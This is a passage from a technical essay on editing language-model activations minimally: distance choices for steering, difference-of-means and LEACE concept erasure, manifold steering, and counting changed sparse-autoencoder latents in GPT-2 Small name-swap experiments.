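The figures for the two larger models cover early and middle layers, and the researchers had to approximate $G$ for these models. In the first row, where only the choice of distance differs, the output-based distance did better than Euclidean distance in 80%, 70% and 87% of cases. Its advantage was not statistically significant in the deepest layers tested in the larger models. $G$ was closer to uniform there, and the gain was largely confined to cases where $q$ was spread over several of $G$'s principal directions, as expected from the theory.

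Some of this success is guaranteed, because for very small edits no Euclidean step can have a lower total KL divergence than FishBack's. The experiments show that the advantage persists for edits large enough to change the verb, and that it applies to the other tokens as well as the total. But they measure only the next-token prediction, so they would miss an edit that left it almost intact and still altered the rest of the paragraph. Verb endings are also an unusually easy case, because it is clear which tokens should change. For a concept such as politeness, it would be hard to say which changes in the output were off-target.

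### Where the difference of means fits in

The most common way to steer a model is to add the difference between its average activations with and without a concept. This edit is minimal in two senses.

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, looked for a single rule to apply to all activations from one group, such as those of toxic texts, so that their average would match another group's. Among affine rules, which multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant, the one with the smallest average squared change simply adds the difference of means, $\Delta\mu$. The reason is that the average squared change splits into two parts:

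$$\text{average of } \lVert \delta \rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta\mu \rVert^2 + \text{average of } \lVert \delta - \Delta\mu \rVert^2.$$

The requirement fixes the first part, and the second is zero only if every activation gets the same edit. This argument holds even if the rule isn't affine, and it also works with $\delta^\top M \delta$ in place of squared length, so the choice of $M$ makes no difference here.

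Groups with matching averages can still differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues also derive a rule, MiMiC, that matches the covariances. With a single coordinate, it would shift one group and then stretch or squeeze it to match the other group's spread. If the two groups already have the same covariance, as the striped and plain animals do, MiMiC reduces to adding $\Delta\mu$.

The second sense concerns a single activation and a probe. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a linear probe, uses the direction $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance within each group. Putting this probe and Mahalanobis distance into the general formula gives

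$$\delta = \frac{\rho \, \Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w} = \frac{\rho \, \Delta\mu}{\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu},$$

because $\Sigma w = \Sigma\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \Delta\mu$. So the smallest Mahalanobis edit that satisfies this probe always points along the difference of means.

For example, the stripes probe had direction $w = (1, 10)$, and raising the average plain animal's score to the average striped animal's required an increase of 8. Since $\Sigma w = (4, 0.4)$ and $w^\top \Sigma w = 8$, the smallest Mahalanobis edit is $(4, 0.4)$, exactly the difference between the two average activations. The implausible result therefore came from pairing the probe with Euclidean distance, not from the probe itself.

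The Euclidean and Mahalanobis edits agree when the difference of means lies along a principal direction. *Genesis Steering* (2026) proves that, under this kind of condition, the difference of means is also the shortest way across the boundary between the groups. Approximate alignment is not enough for the edits to agree. In the stripes example, the difference of means almost lies along the first principal direction, but the small remainder is in a coordinate with so little variance that the probe gives it a large weight.

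Another argument for the difference of means involves no distance. The research group EleutherAI considered a network that reads a concept along some direction we don't know. If a linear readout predicts our labels better than a constant guess would, its direction must have a positive dot product with $\Delta\mu$, so adding $\Delta\mu$ raises it. An edit in any other direction lowers some such readout. For example, a readout with direction (1, −3) would rise by 2.8 under the edit (4, 0.4) but fall by 2.3 under the shortest stripes edit, (0.08, 0.79). The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, whose size could be tiny. If we knew the network's own readout direction, a step along it would raise the readout most for a given Euclidean length.

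### LEACE: removing a concept with the least change

Sometimes the aim is to remove a concept altogether, as with the hospital that wants to share its activations. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when all the groups have the same average activation. This covers the usual training losses, including cross-entropy. It then finds the affine rule that achieves this with the smallest average squared change. For a yes-or-no concept, the rule is

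$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w^\top \Sigma w}\,\Delta\mu, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all activations. This is the Mahalanobis edit from above, with the target set to the average probe score. LEACE reads the concept along the probe direction and removes it along the difference of means.

Earlier methods usually used an ordinary perpendicular projection to remove the activation's component along a single direction. Removing the component along $\Delta\mu$ also makes the group averages equal, but it changes the activations more than necessary. For example, a striped animal at (2, 0) has a probe score of 2, so LEACE subtracts a quarter of (4, 0.4) and moves it to (1, −0.1). The perpendicular projection moves it to about (0.02, −0.20), almost twice as far. Across all the animals, with the two groups equally common, the average squared change is 6.1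 for LEACE and 8.0 for the projection.

The LEACE rule is the best one for every choice of $M$, Euclidean and Mahalanobis included. That may seem odd when the edits for a single probe depended so much on $M$. A probe sets one condition that all the coordinates satisfy together, so $M$ decides how much each coordinate contributes. Erasure sets a separate condition for each coordinate, since each must have the same average in both groups. We can minimise the change in every coordinate separately, so there is nothing for the weights to trade off. (If $M$ isn't diagonal, the same argument works in a basis where it is.)

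The change can be smaller if we know which group each activation belongs to. EleutherAI derives the best rule for that case. For a yes-or-no concept, the rule shifts each group so that its average matches the overall average. In the stripes example, every striped animal moves by (−2, −0.2) and every plain one by (2, 0.2), so the average squared change is 4.0.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score with the same average in two groups can still help tell them apart, as measured by AUROC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked. Suppose a score is always 0 in one group, while in the other it is 1 for 90% of the members and −9 for the rest. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.9.

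Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) show in *MidSteer* that doubling the LEACE step reverses the concept's relationship with the activations instead of erasing it, again with the least average change. The striped animal at (2, 0) moves to (0, −0.2), and its probe score goes from 2 to −2. This is closer to a counterfactual than erasure is, because the result has a definite new value for the concept. Practitioners often use a simpler version that subtracts twice the component along a direction. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that this version is optimal if the activations average zero and vary equally in all directions. Real activations don't meet these conditions.

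### Distance along a curve

Every distance so far uses the same weights along the whole path, or at least over a small step. The activations for some sets of concepts lie on a curve, where the sensible weights change from place to place.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for all questions with the same answer. The seven averages formed a loop with the days in order, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them.

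If the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance would be 0.87 between neighbouring days and 1.95 between days three apart, which is 2.2 times as far. Measured along the circle, it would be three times as far. The midpoint of the straight line between Tuesday and Friday would be 0.22 from the centre, near the average of all seven days, where no real activation for a single day would be.

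The researchers moved activations from one answer to another both ways, testing 50 points on each route. Along the curve, the model's preferred answer went through the days in order. Along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle it sometimes preferred an unrelated word to any of the days. To score this, they measured how far the outputs were from the ones the model gives without editing:

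| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the outputs were 2.8 times closer to natural ones. Distance along the curve was also a better guide to how much the output changed. For ages, its correlation with the distance between outputs was 0.999, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distance.

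The route matters for a minimal edit, which stops as soon as the answer changes, because stopping partway along the straight line leaves the activation in the region where the model behaved strangely. An edit that goes all the way to Friday ends at the same activation by either route.

To fit the curve, someone has to label the answers, put them in order and decide whether the ends meet. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, avoid these steps by training a small network to place activations far apart when they lead to different outputs. Its distances gave more natural outputs than the earlier methods for weekdays and months, but less natural ones for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. The method still needs a list of the answer words, which doesn't exist for most things a language model represents.

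### Which answers depend on the axes?

Euclidean distance, COAST and distance along a curve give the same edit after any rotation of the axes, unlike L0 and L1. Changing the units is a harder test. In the first example, suppose we record the first coordinate in units twice as large. Its numbers halve, its variance falls from 4 to 1, and the probe direction becomes (2, 1). Converted back to the original units, the smallest edits are now:

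| Measure minimised | Before the change of units | After |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Mahalanobis | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Weighted by Σ | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.2) |

The Σ-weighted edit has switched from mostly changing one coordinate to mostly changing the other. The Mahalanobis edit stays the same under this or any other invertible linear change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix changes along with the units. Adding the difference of means and applying LEACE also give the same edits in any such coordinates. FishBack's measure of output change is unaffected too, since it depends only on the model's predictions. But Wang and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $G$ to make it invertible, and that term is Euclidean, so it does depend on the coordinates. Oozeer and colleagues need the same addition and describe it as part of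 their distance, not just a numerical convenience.

The effect of a change of units depends on where the edit is. In the residual stream, rotations leave the network's function intact, but rescaling single coordinates generally doesn't, because normalisation mixes them. For a ReLU neuron, however, we can halve the incoming weights and bias and double the outgoing weights, which halves the neuron's activations without changing the network's function. Euclidean distance between neuron activations therefore depends on which of these equivalent sets of weights the network uses, but the number of neurons edited doesn't.

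Even distances that stay the same under every change of axes don't measure how many concepts an edit changes. They add up squared changes, so a few large changes can give the same total as many small ones. For example, an edit that changes one other concept's readout by 1 has the same total as an edit that changes a hundred other readouts by 0.1 each.

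## Changing a name in GPT-2 Small by editing at most k latents

We can limit how many concepts an edit changes by describing the activation as a sum of SAE latents and capping how many of them may change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their cap works like an L0 limit on changes to a loan application, except that it counts latents instead of named columns. An earlier preprint, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), includes some results that the published version leaves out.

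### A sentence with a known counterfactual

The test sentences resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small usually continues with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John, whose name appears twice) and the order in which the two names first appear. They took these attributes from Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), who traced how the model solves the task. Some of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, detect which name appears twice and where. Others pass on a signal to ignore that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. The edits apply to 64-coordinate vectors inside these heads.

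To see what a perfect edit from Mary to Anna would do, we first run the model on the sentence with Anna in place of Mary and record the activation, called the counterfactual activation. We then run the model on the original sentence, replace the whole activation with the counterfactual one, and note the next word. An edit to a few latents succeeds if it produces the same next word.

The test is not very informative about the subject. If Tom replaces John in both places, the right answer is still Mary, so an unedited activation often scores nearly as well as a perfect edit. Changing the order of the names is more informative because it disrupts the signal about which name to ignore.

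### A dictionary made from labels

Before turning to SAEs, Makelov and colleagues checked that a small edit was possible at all. They built what they call a supervised dictionary, with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for Mary as indirect object is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = (\text{average activation when the indirect object is Mary}) - (\text{average of all activations}).$$

The overall average plus three such vectors, one per attribute, approximates any activation in the task. Changing Mary to Anna means swapping one vector for another:

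$$h' = h - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Anna}}.$$

The overall average cancels, so this is the familiar edit of adding a difference of means. According to the preprint, these swaps agreed with the full replacement more than 80% of the time, excluding the subject edits for which the test was barely informative. Linear probes on the edited activations mostly detected the new value of the edited attribute and the old values of the other two.

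A two-vector edit can therefore change one attribute and leave the others alone, which sets a standard for judging the SAEs. But the researchers had to know the right attributes. When they instead described each sentence by its first, second and third names, the resulting dictionary approximated the model's behaviour poorly.

### Choosing the latents

An SAE's latents come without labels, so a search has to find the ones to change. Let $h$ be the original activation and $h^*$ the counterfactual one. Latent $i$ has decoder direction $u_i$, value $z_i$ in the original and value $z^*_i$ in the counterfactual. The problem is

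$$\min_{R,\,A} \; \Big\lVert h - \sum_{i \in R} z_i u_i + \sum_{i \in A} z^*_i u_i - h^* \Big\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |R \cup A| \le k.$$

$R$ is the set of latents to remove, chosen from those active in the original, and $A$ is the set to add, chosen from those active in the counterfactual. The smallest useful limit is $k = 2$, which allows one removal and one addition, as in the supervised edit.

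With $k = 2$, a computer can try every possible edit. If each activation has 25 active latents, there are up to 50 possible changes and 1,225 pairs of them. But there are about 16 million sets of six, and the general problem is NP-hard because it includes the subset-sum problem as a special case. The subset-sum problem asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, and choosing which latents to remove would be the same problem if all the decoder directions lay along one line.

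Makelov and colleagues therefore used a greedy algorithm. An algorithm of this kind makes one change at a time, always choosing the one that brings the activation closest to the target. Suppose that $h = 3u_1 + u_2$ and $h^* = 3u_3 + u_2$, where the three directions have length 1 and are at right angles:

| Step | Activation | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $3u_1 + u_2$ | √18 ≈ 4.24 |
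| Remove latent 1 | $u_2$ | 3 |
| Add latent 3 | $3u_3 + u_2$ | 0 |

Latent 2 has the same value in both activations, so the algorithm leaves it unchanged. Removing it first would have increased the distance to 4.36.

When the directions overlap, the greedy choice can miss the best set. Suppose the target differs from the original by (10, 0), and three available latents contribute (4, 0), (3, 8) and (3, −8). The algorithm adds the first, which leaves a distance of 6, and adding either the second or the third would then increase it. Adding the second and third without the first would have left a distance of 4. If the greedy algorithm uses six latents to change the name, a smaller set might also work.

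The search also minimises Euclidean distance to the target activation, but the edit's success depends on the model's next word. Another set of latents of the same size might leave the activation further from the target yet change the answer more reliably. Makelov and colleagues mention choosing latents by their effect on the output instead, but preferred distance because it is intuitive and takes little compute to optimise.

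Some edits fail regardless of the search method. The edit keeps the SAE's reconstruction error from the original activation, so if that error encodes part of the name "Mary", editing any number of latents will not remove that part.

The limit $k$ also applies to each activation separately. To change the indirect object in the name movers and their backups, the researchers edited 11 heads at once, each with its own SAE, so $k = 2$ allows changes to up to two latents per head, or 22 in total. The supervised edit also makes a swap in every head, so comparing it with the SAE edit is fair.

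### Weighing what the edit removes

In the orthogonal example, two changes were enough, but they replaced most of the activation. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues gave each latent a weight, its share of the reconstruction. If $r = \sum_i z_i u_i$ is the reconstruction without the decoder's bias, the weight of latent $i$ is

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{z_i u_i \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert_2^2},$$

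and the weights add up to 1. For $3u_1 + u_2$, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so removing latent 1 discards 90% of the reconstruction. If the original had been $u_1 + 3u_2$ and the target $u_3 + 3u_2$, the edit would again have changed two latents but discarded only 10%.

An extreme case shows why the count needs this check. The dataset has 216 names, so there are about 93,000 combinations of indirect object, subject and order. If an SAE had a separate latent for each combination, every activation would have exactly one active latent, and any edit, even to the order alone, would take just two changes. This dictionary would be ideal by the count, but it wouldn't separate the attributes at all, because each edit would replace the entire reconstruction.

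The researchers compared the weight that each SAE edit removed with the weight that the supervised edit removed. They didn't count the latents that an edit added, so an edit that removed little and added a lot would look smaller than it was.

### How many latents it took

The results depended heavily on the SAE's type and training data. Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs only on activations from the task sentences and others on those from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

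| Dictionary | Changes allowed per activation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2 | Over 80% agreement with the full replacement |
| Task SAE, original L1 type | 2, 4 or 6 | Changed the order and, to a small extent, the indirect object |
| Task SAE, gated or TopK | 2 | Close to the supervised dictionary, especially TopK |
| General-text SAE, original L1 type | 4 to 32 | Often needed 32 or more for a clear effect |
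| Task SAE with random fixed directions | 2, 4 or 6 | Much worse than an ordinary task SAE |

The preprint tested only the original type of SAE and concluded that SAEs fell short of the supervised dictionary. The published version added TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. With only two edits, these newer SAEs nearly matched the supervised dictionary. Raising the limit from two edits to six helped the original type only marginally, so the newer SAEs' success came from better directions rather than a looser limit.

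The TopK SAEs had favourable conditions, though. They used exactly three active latents, the same number as the supervised dictionary, and were trained on sentences built from a few templates. An SAE for general text also has to represent everything else the model reads.

That probably explains much of the trouble with the general-text SAEs. They also reconstructed the task activations less well, and their successful edits often removed a total weight close to 1, which nearly overwrote the reconstruction. But all the general-text SAEs in GPT-2 Small were of the original type, which did poorly even when trained on the task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training data from that of the SAE's design.

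The last row is a control. Makelov and colleagues fixed the decoder directions at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the SAE, so it had to describe activations as sparse sums of random vectors. If these edits had worked as well as the others, the learned directions would not have mattered. The control edits worked much worse than edits with ordinary task SAEs but, according to the preprint, about as well as edits with general-text SAEs. Unlike the general-text SAEs, though, the control SAEs had the advantage of encoders trained on the task sentences.

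The researchers also tried choosing latents by label instead of running a new search for each sentence. They scored each latent by how closely its activity matched an attribute value, such as "the indirect object is John", then removed the best matches for the old value and added the best matches for the new one. With task SAEs, this worked only slightly less well than the search. Labels did better here than in Guo and colleagues' work, where discovery scores predicted the effect of an edit poorly, but the task SAEs had far fewer concepts that could be confused.

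### Two more tasks

The published version adds two smaller experiments. In the first, the prompt says that a war lasted "from the year 1715 to the year 17", and GPT-2 Small should complete the second year so that it is later than the first. The researchers changed the starting year in seven attention heads, using task SAEs of the original type. Editing two latents per head was enough to match the full replacement's prediction in 90% of cases, compared with 38% for no edit. SAEs of the original type can evidently support very sparse edits on some tasks.

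The second experiment used a 33-million-parameter model and TopK SAEs, both trained on the same children's stories. In each prompt, a child loves an animal and a sport, such as cats and football, and the text ends with "really loved both". The aim was to change the animal without affecting the sport, or the reverse.

The supervised edit to the animal worked nearly as well as replacing the activation. The model scored the new animal highest among the six in the dataset 73% of the time, compared with 77% for the full replacement. Its accuracy on the sport fell from 86% to 83%. The SAE edits changed two, four, six or eight latents, and none matched the supervised edit. These SAEs used the newer TopK design, so that design alone doesn't make a dictionary trained on general text suitable for edits this sparse.

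### Concepts with no latent, and concepts with too many

Makelov and colleagues found two reasons why latents may not correspond to the attributes. They call the first "feature occlusion". One of the name mover heads uses a vector that carries both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either has a similar effect on the output. SAEs trained on this vector had a recognisable latent for up to 85% of the names as indirect object, but for at most 22 of the 216 names as subject, even with 8,192 latents and a wide range of training settings.

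The supervised vectors for the indirect object are slightly longer on average than those for the subject, so an SAE that misses them has a larger reconstruction error. When the researchers subtracted part of the indirect-object vectors from the activations, the SAEs learned more subject latents, and the number grew with the amount subtracted. A made-up dataset with only this difference in length produced a similar pattern. A concept that the model uses may therefore have no latent of its own simply because another concept in the same activation is slightly larger.

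The second problem is over-splitting. The order of the names has only two values, so two latents should be enough to represent it. The SAEs often used ten or more, each active on a small group of sentences with no obvious theme. These groups were more similar across training runs and training datasets than expected by chance, so random noise in training doesn't fully explain the splitting.

Makelov and colleagues give a possible explanation using a simple model. They drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions and compared an SAE with one latent per cloud to one with 1,000 latents in random directions. The larger SAE had the lower training loss at every sparsity penalty they tried, even with unlimited data. The two-latent SAE can only encode which cloud a point belongs to, while extra latents can also encode where in the cloud it lies. Encoding this detail lowers the training loss,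 which has no term that penalizes splitting a concept across latents.

Over-splitting doesn't necessarily increase the number of latents in an edit. If the groups hardly overlap, each sentence activates only one or two of the order latents, and swapping those may be enough. But another sentence would need a different swap. Because the search starts over for each sentence, it can return $k = 2$ every time even though no single pair of latents represents the order.

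Makelov and colleagues describe a dictionary in which each latent stands for two names and each name activates two latents. For example, four latents could stand for Mary and John, John and Anna, Anna and Tom, and Tom and Mary. Changing Mary to John then takes one removal and one addition, because the two names share a latent, while changing Mary to Anna takes two of each. The researchers thought that their SAEs resembled this arrangement more than one with a latent for each name. The smallest $k$ may therefore depend on which name we want, although a person would describe both edits as changing one name.

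### The same test on public SAEs

Makelov and colleagues needed a separate SAE for each vector they edited, and they needed to know in advance which attention heads mattered. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) removed both requirements by using public SAEs trained on the residual stream and finding the relevant heads automatically with gradients. To describe a head's output, they took the active residual-stream latents whose directions were closest to that of the output and recalculated the latents' values to fit it.

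On the Mary and John task, they allowed 4, 8 or 16 changes with SAEs of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. The supervised edits succeeded more than 90% of the time for all three attributes. With the SAEs, even 16 changes had no significant effect on the predictions for the subject and the order. The larger SAE did somewhat better on the indirect object, but worse than the supervised dictionary. The subject result is more informative here than in the earlier study because a perfect subject edit in these heads did change the next word, often to something general such as "the".

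Venhoff and colleagues also tested a task in which the model continues an earlier pattern of names. In Gemma-2-2B, a model about twenty times the size of GPT-2 Small, changing 16 latents raised the success rate from 0% to between 40% and 50% in the group of heads with the clearest results. The supervised edits exceeded 80%. A larger model and newer SAEs made sparse edits more effective, but changing 16 latents was still much less effective than using one pair of supervised vectors.

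Some of this gap may come from using the SAEs on vectors they weren't trained to reconstruct. A residual-stream SAE is trained to reconstruct the sum of many heads' outputs, and may represent one head's contribution only indirectly. Venhoff and colleagues defend this use by pointing out that their results resemble those of Makelov and colleagues for general-text SAEs, which didn't have this mismatch.

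### What later SAEs have done

Most of these SAEs date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. One of its tests, RAVEL, resembles the name swap. It takes the latents for "Paris" and gives some of them the values they have for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended attribute and how well it preserves the others.

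Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes, did best on this test, although they reconstructed activations slightly less well than other types. The training measures researchers usually report were therefore a poor guide to which SAE was best for editing.

RAVEL doesn't determine how many latents an edit needs, because an optimiser learns which values to transfer, with no fixed limit on their number. The number of latents active in each activation also matters. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a RAVEL score of 0.65 for its SAE, which uses more latents for more complex inputs. Some other SAE types reached that score only with more than 1,000 active latents per activation. An edit that transfers a few hundred values could therefore score well without being sparse in any useful sense.

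Karvonen and colleagues note that changing a few key latents can alter a model's behaviour even when a concept is spread over many. They therefore test whether a probe can still detect the concept after they set latents to zero, using sets of 5 to 500 latents and concentrating on 20. Removing a concept completely requires a set that includes every latent carrying it, which can be more latents than are needed to change the output. For example, two latents may be enough to change "Mary" to "Anna" in the output while a dozen others still carry information about Mary.

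Simple baselines beat the SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, and small differences between SAE types may not be meaningful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites Chanin (2026), who found noise in several SAE benchmarks. Delisle and Tan also report that the latents with the largest effects often don't reappear when the same SAE is retrained.

### When there is no counterfactual prompt

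The procedure requires a second sentence, which supplies the latents to add, their values, the target of the search and the standard for success. Because this sentence already provides an activation for "Anna", the search only has to determine how much of that activation to copy. Brughmans and colleagues' method for tabular data also takes its new values from a real example.

Copying latents from a real example has an advantage over making the shortest edit that satisfies a probe, because each added latent has a value the model produced. The combination may still be unusual because it mixes latents from two sentences.

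For names in a template, the second sentence is easy to write. Makelov and colleagues note that such a counterfactual isn't guaranteed to exist for other kinds of text. Suppose we want the smallest edit that makes a model's reply less sarcastic. We could rewrite the prompt in many ways, each changing some of the wording along with the tone, and each giving a different target activation and possibly a different $k$. A poor rewrite could make the edit look larger than necessary, because the search would also be matching changes unrelated to sarcasm.

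The alternative is to specify the output and search for latent values that produce it. *TimeSAE* (2026) does this to explain time-series models. The user selects some latents, for example the most influential ones, and gradient descent adjusts their values until the output is within a set tolerance of the target. This requires no counterfactual input, but the user has to decide in advance which latents may change, and the search has no real example to keep their values realistic.

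## How the number of changed latents depends on the dictionary and the encoder

A search over latents, with or without a counterfactual prompt, counts changes in the latents of one SAE. Another SAE trained on the same activations may give a different count for the same edit. Even with a single SAE, the count can change if we re-encode the edited activation, or pass it through the encoder again to see which latents are now active. Re-encoding often shows changes in latents that the edit was supposed to leave alone.

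### One vector, two counts

Suppose an SAE's three decoder directions are the ones 120° apart from the earlier example. They add up to zero, so

$$-d_3 = d_1 + d_2.$$

Lowering the third latent by 1 therefore moves the activation by the same vector as raising the first two by 1 each. The network receives the same activation either way, but the first edit changes one latent and the second changes two. Latent values can't be negative, so if the third latent is already off, only the second edit is possible.

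Real SAEs have much more of this slack. With 4,096 latents for 512 coordinates, the code can change in at least 3,584 independent ways without changing the decoded activation, although many of these changes would make some latent negative.

We could agree to use the smallest number of latents that produces the edit, which can single out one set of latents. If every group of $2k$ decoder directions is linearly independent, two different changes to at most $k$ latents can't produce the same vector, because their difference would be a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, modify the TopK SAE and report that its dictionaries then approximately satisfy a stronger version of this condition.

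That determines the count only for a given dictionary. If we added a latent with direction $d_1 + d_2$, the same edit could be made by changing one latent instead of two. We could do this for any edit by adding a latent in its direction, just as we could always rotate the axes so that an edit changes a single coordinate.

### Larger dictionaries

Researchers have to choose how many latents an SAE should have, though in practice nobody adds latents to suit an edit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any size gives a set of latents that is complete and can't be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents.

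Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding latents from a larger SAE to it. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE was missing information. If it gets worse, the combined SAE is representing the same information twice, and the new latent should replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead. A threshold of 0.7 on the cosine similarity between decoder directions separated the two cases fairly well.

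Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no counterpart that similar in the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where this latent is active, the smallest SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. Removing "make sure" might mean changing one latent in the larger SAE, but in the smaller one, some of the information about the phrase is probably in the reconstruction error, which the standard edit leaves in place.

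That seems to favour the largest SAE available, but larger SAEs also merge concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates one latent instead of two. The training objective rewards this because the code is sparser. Here is how many latents change in each SAE:

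| Edit | Six separate latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square to red square | 2 | 2 |
| Blue square to red circle | 4 | 2 |

The SAE with separate latents gives a higher count when both colour and shape change than when only one does. The SAE with combined latents gives 2 in either case, so its count does not measure how much has changed.

To see whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, in this case one of their larger ones with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents and uses about four of them to describe each direction. The direction for "Einstein" breaks down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. "Rugby" breaks down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.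 Switching off the "Einstein" latent therefore counts as one change in the original SAE but several in the meta-SAE.

These breakdowns are only partly accurate. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what distinguishes "Einstein" from other German scientists may be in the remainder. The parts do carry information about the whole latent, since a language model given descriptions of them picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, but an SAE that small lacks some of the information in larger ones, so its latents aren't a complete set of basic units either.

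### A different random seed

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the similarity within pairs, and called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

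Only 30% of the latents were shared for SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were clearly interpretable, so they weren't all failures of training.

Leask and colleagues had found a match for 94% of latents between SAEs of the same size. Their SAEs used the original L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK, and also found more agreement with L1. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the difference on GPT-2 with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other training runs had one with a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did:

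| SAE type | Average active latents | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The L1 SAE was far more repeatable but reconstructed the activations less well. Training a TopK SAE for longer reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

This may matter less for counterfactual edits than the percentages suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable and unstable latents, using four times as many unstable ones because they are active less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the model's next-token predictions. An edit that changes the output may therefore tend to involve latents that also appear in other runs. This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that the latents with the largest effects often fail to reappear, but the two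 findings could both be right, since we can infer little about a group's most influential latents from the group's average effect.

The unstable latents differed individually between runs but collectively occupied similar subspaces, so they weren't random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data containing 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run produced a different set. An edit within such a plane might therefore change one latent in one run and two or three in another. This is the same problem as rotated axes, but confined to part of the activation space.

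Comparing decoder directions is also only one way to match latents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have the same direction but never be active together, or perpendicular directions but always be active together. Both properties matter for an edit, because a latent's direction determines how the activation moves and its activity determines whether there is anything to switch off.

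### When a specific latent replaces a general one

A latent can be off even when the concept it seems to represent is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a latent in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that is active on most words starting with S but off for "short", although the model can spell it. A latent for "short" is active instead, and its direction includes a small "starts with S" component. The "short" latent is about a fifth as well aligned with a probe for starting with S as the general latent, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that component.

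Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by switching off the "short" latent, which strongly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. They call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general concept.

Sparsity encourages absorption whenever one concept implies another. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Two separate latents would each need a value of 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2. A single latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the activation equally well with a value of √2 ≈ 1.41. In a toy model with four features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with another, its latent absorbed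 the other feature.

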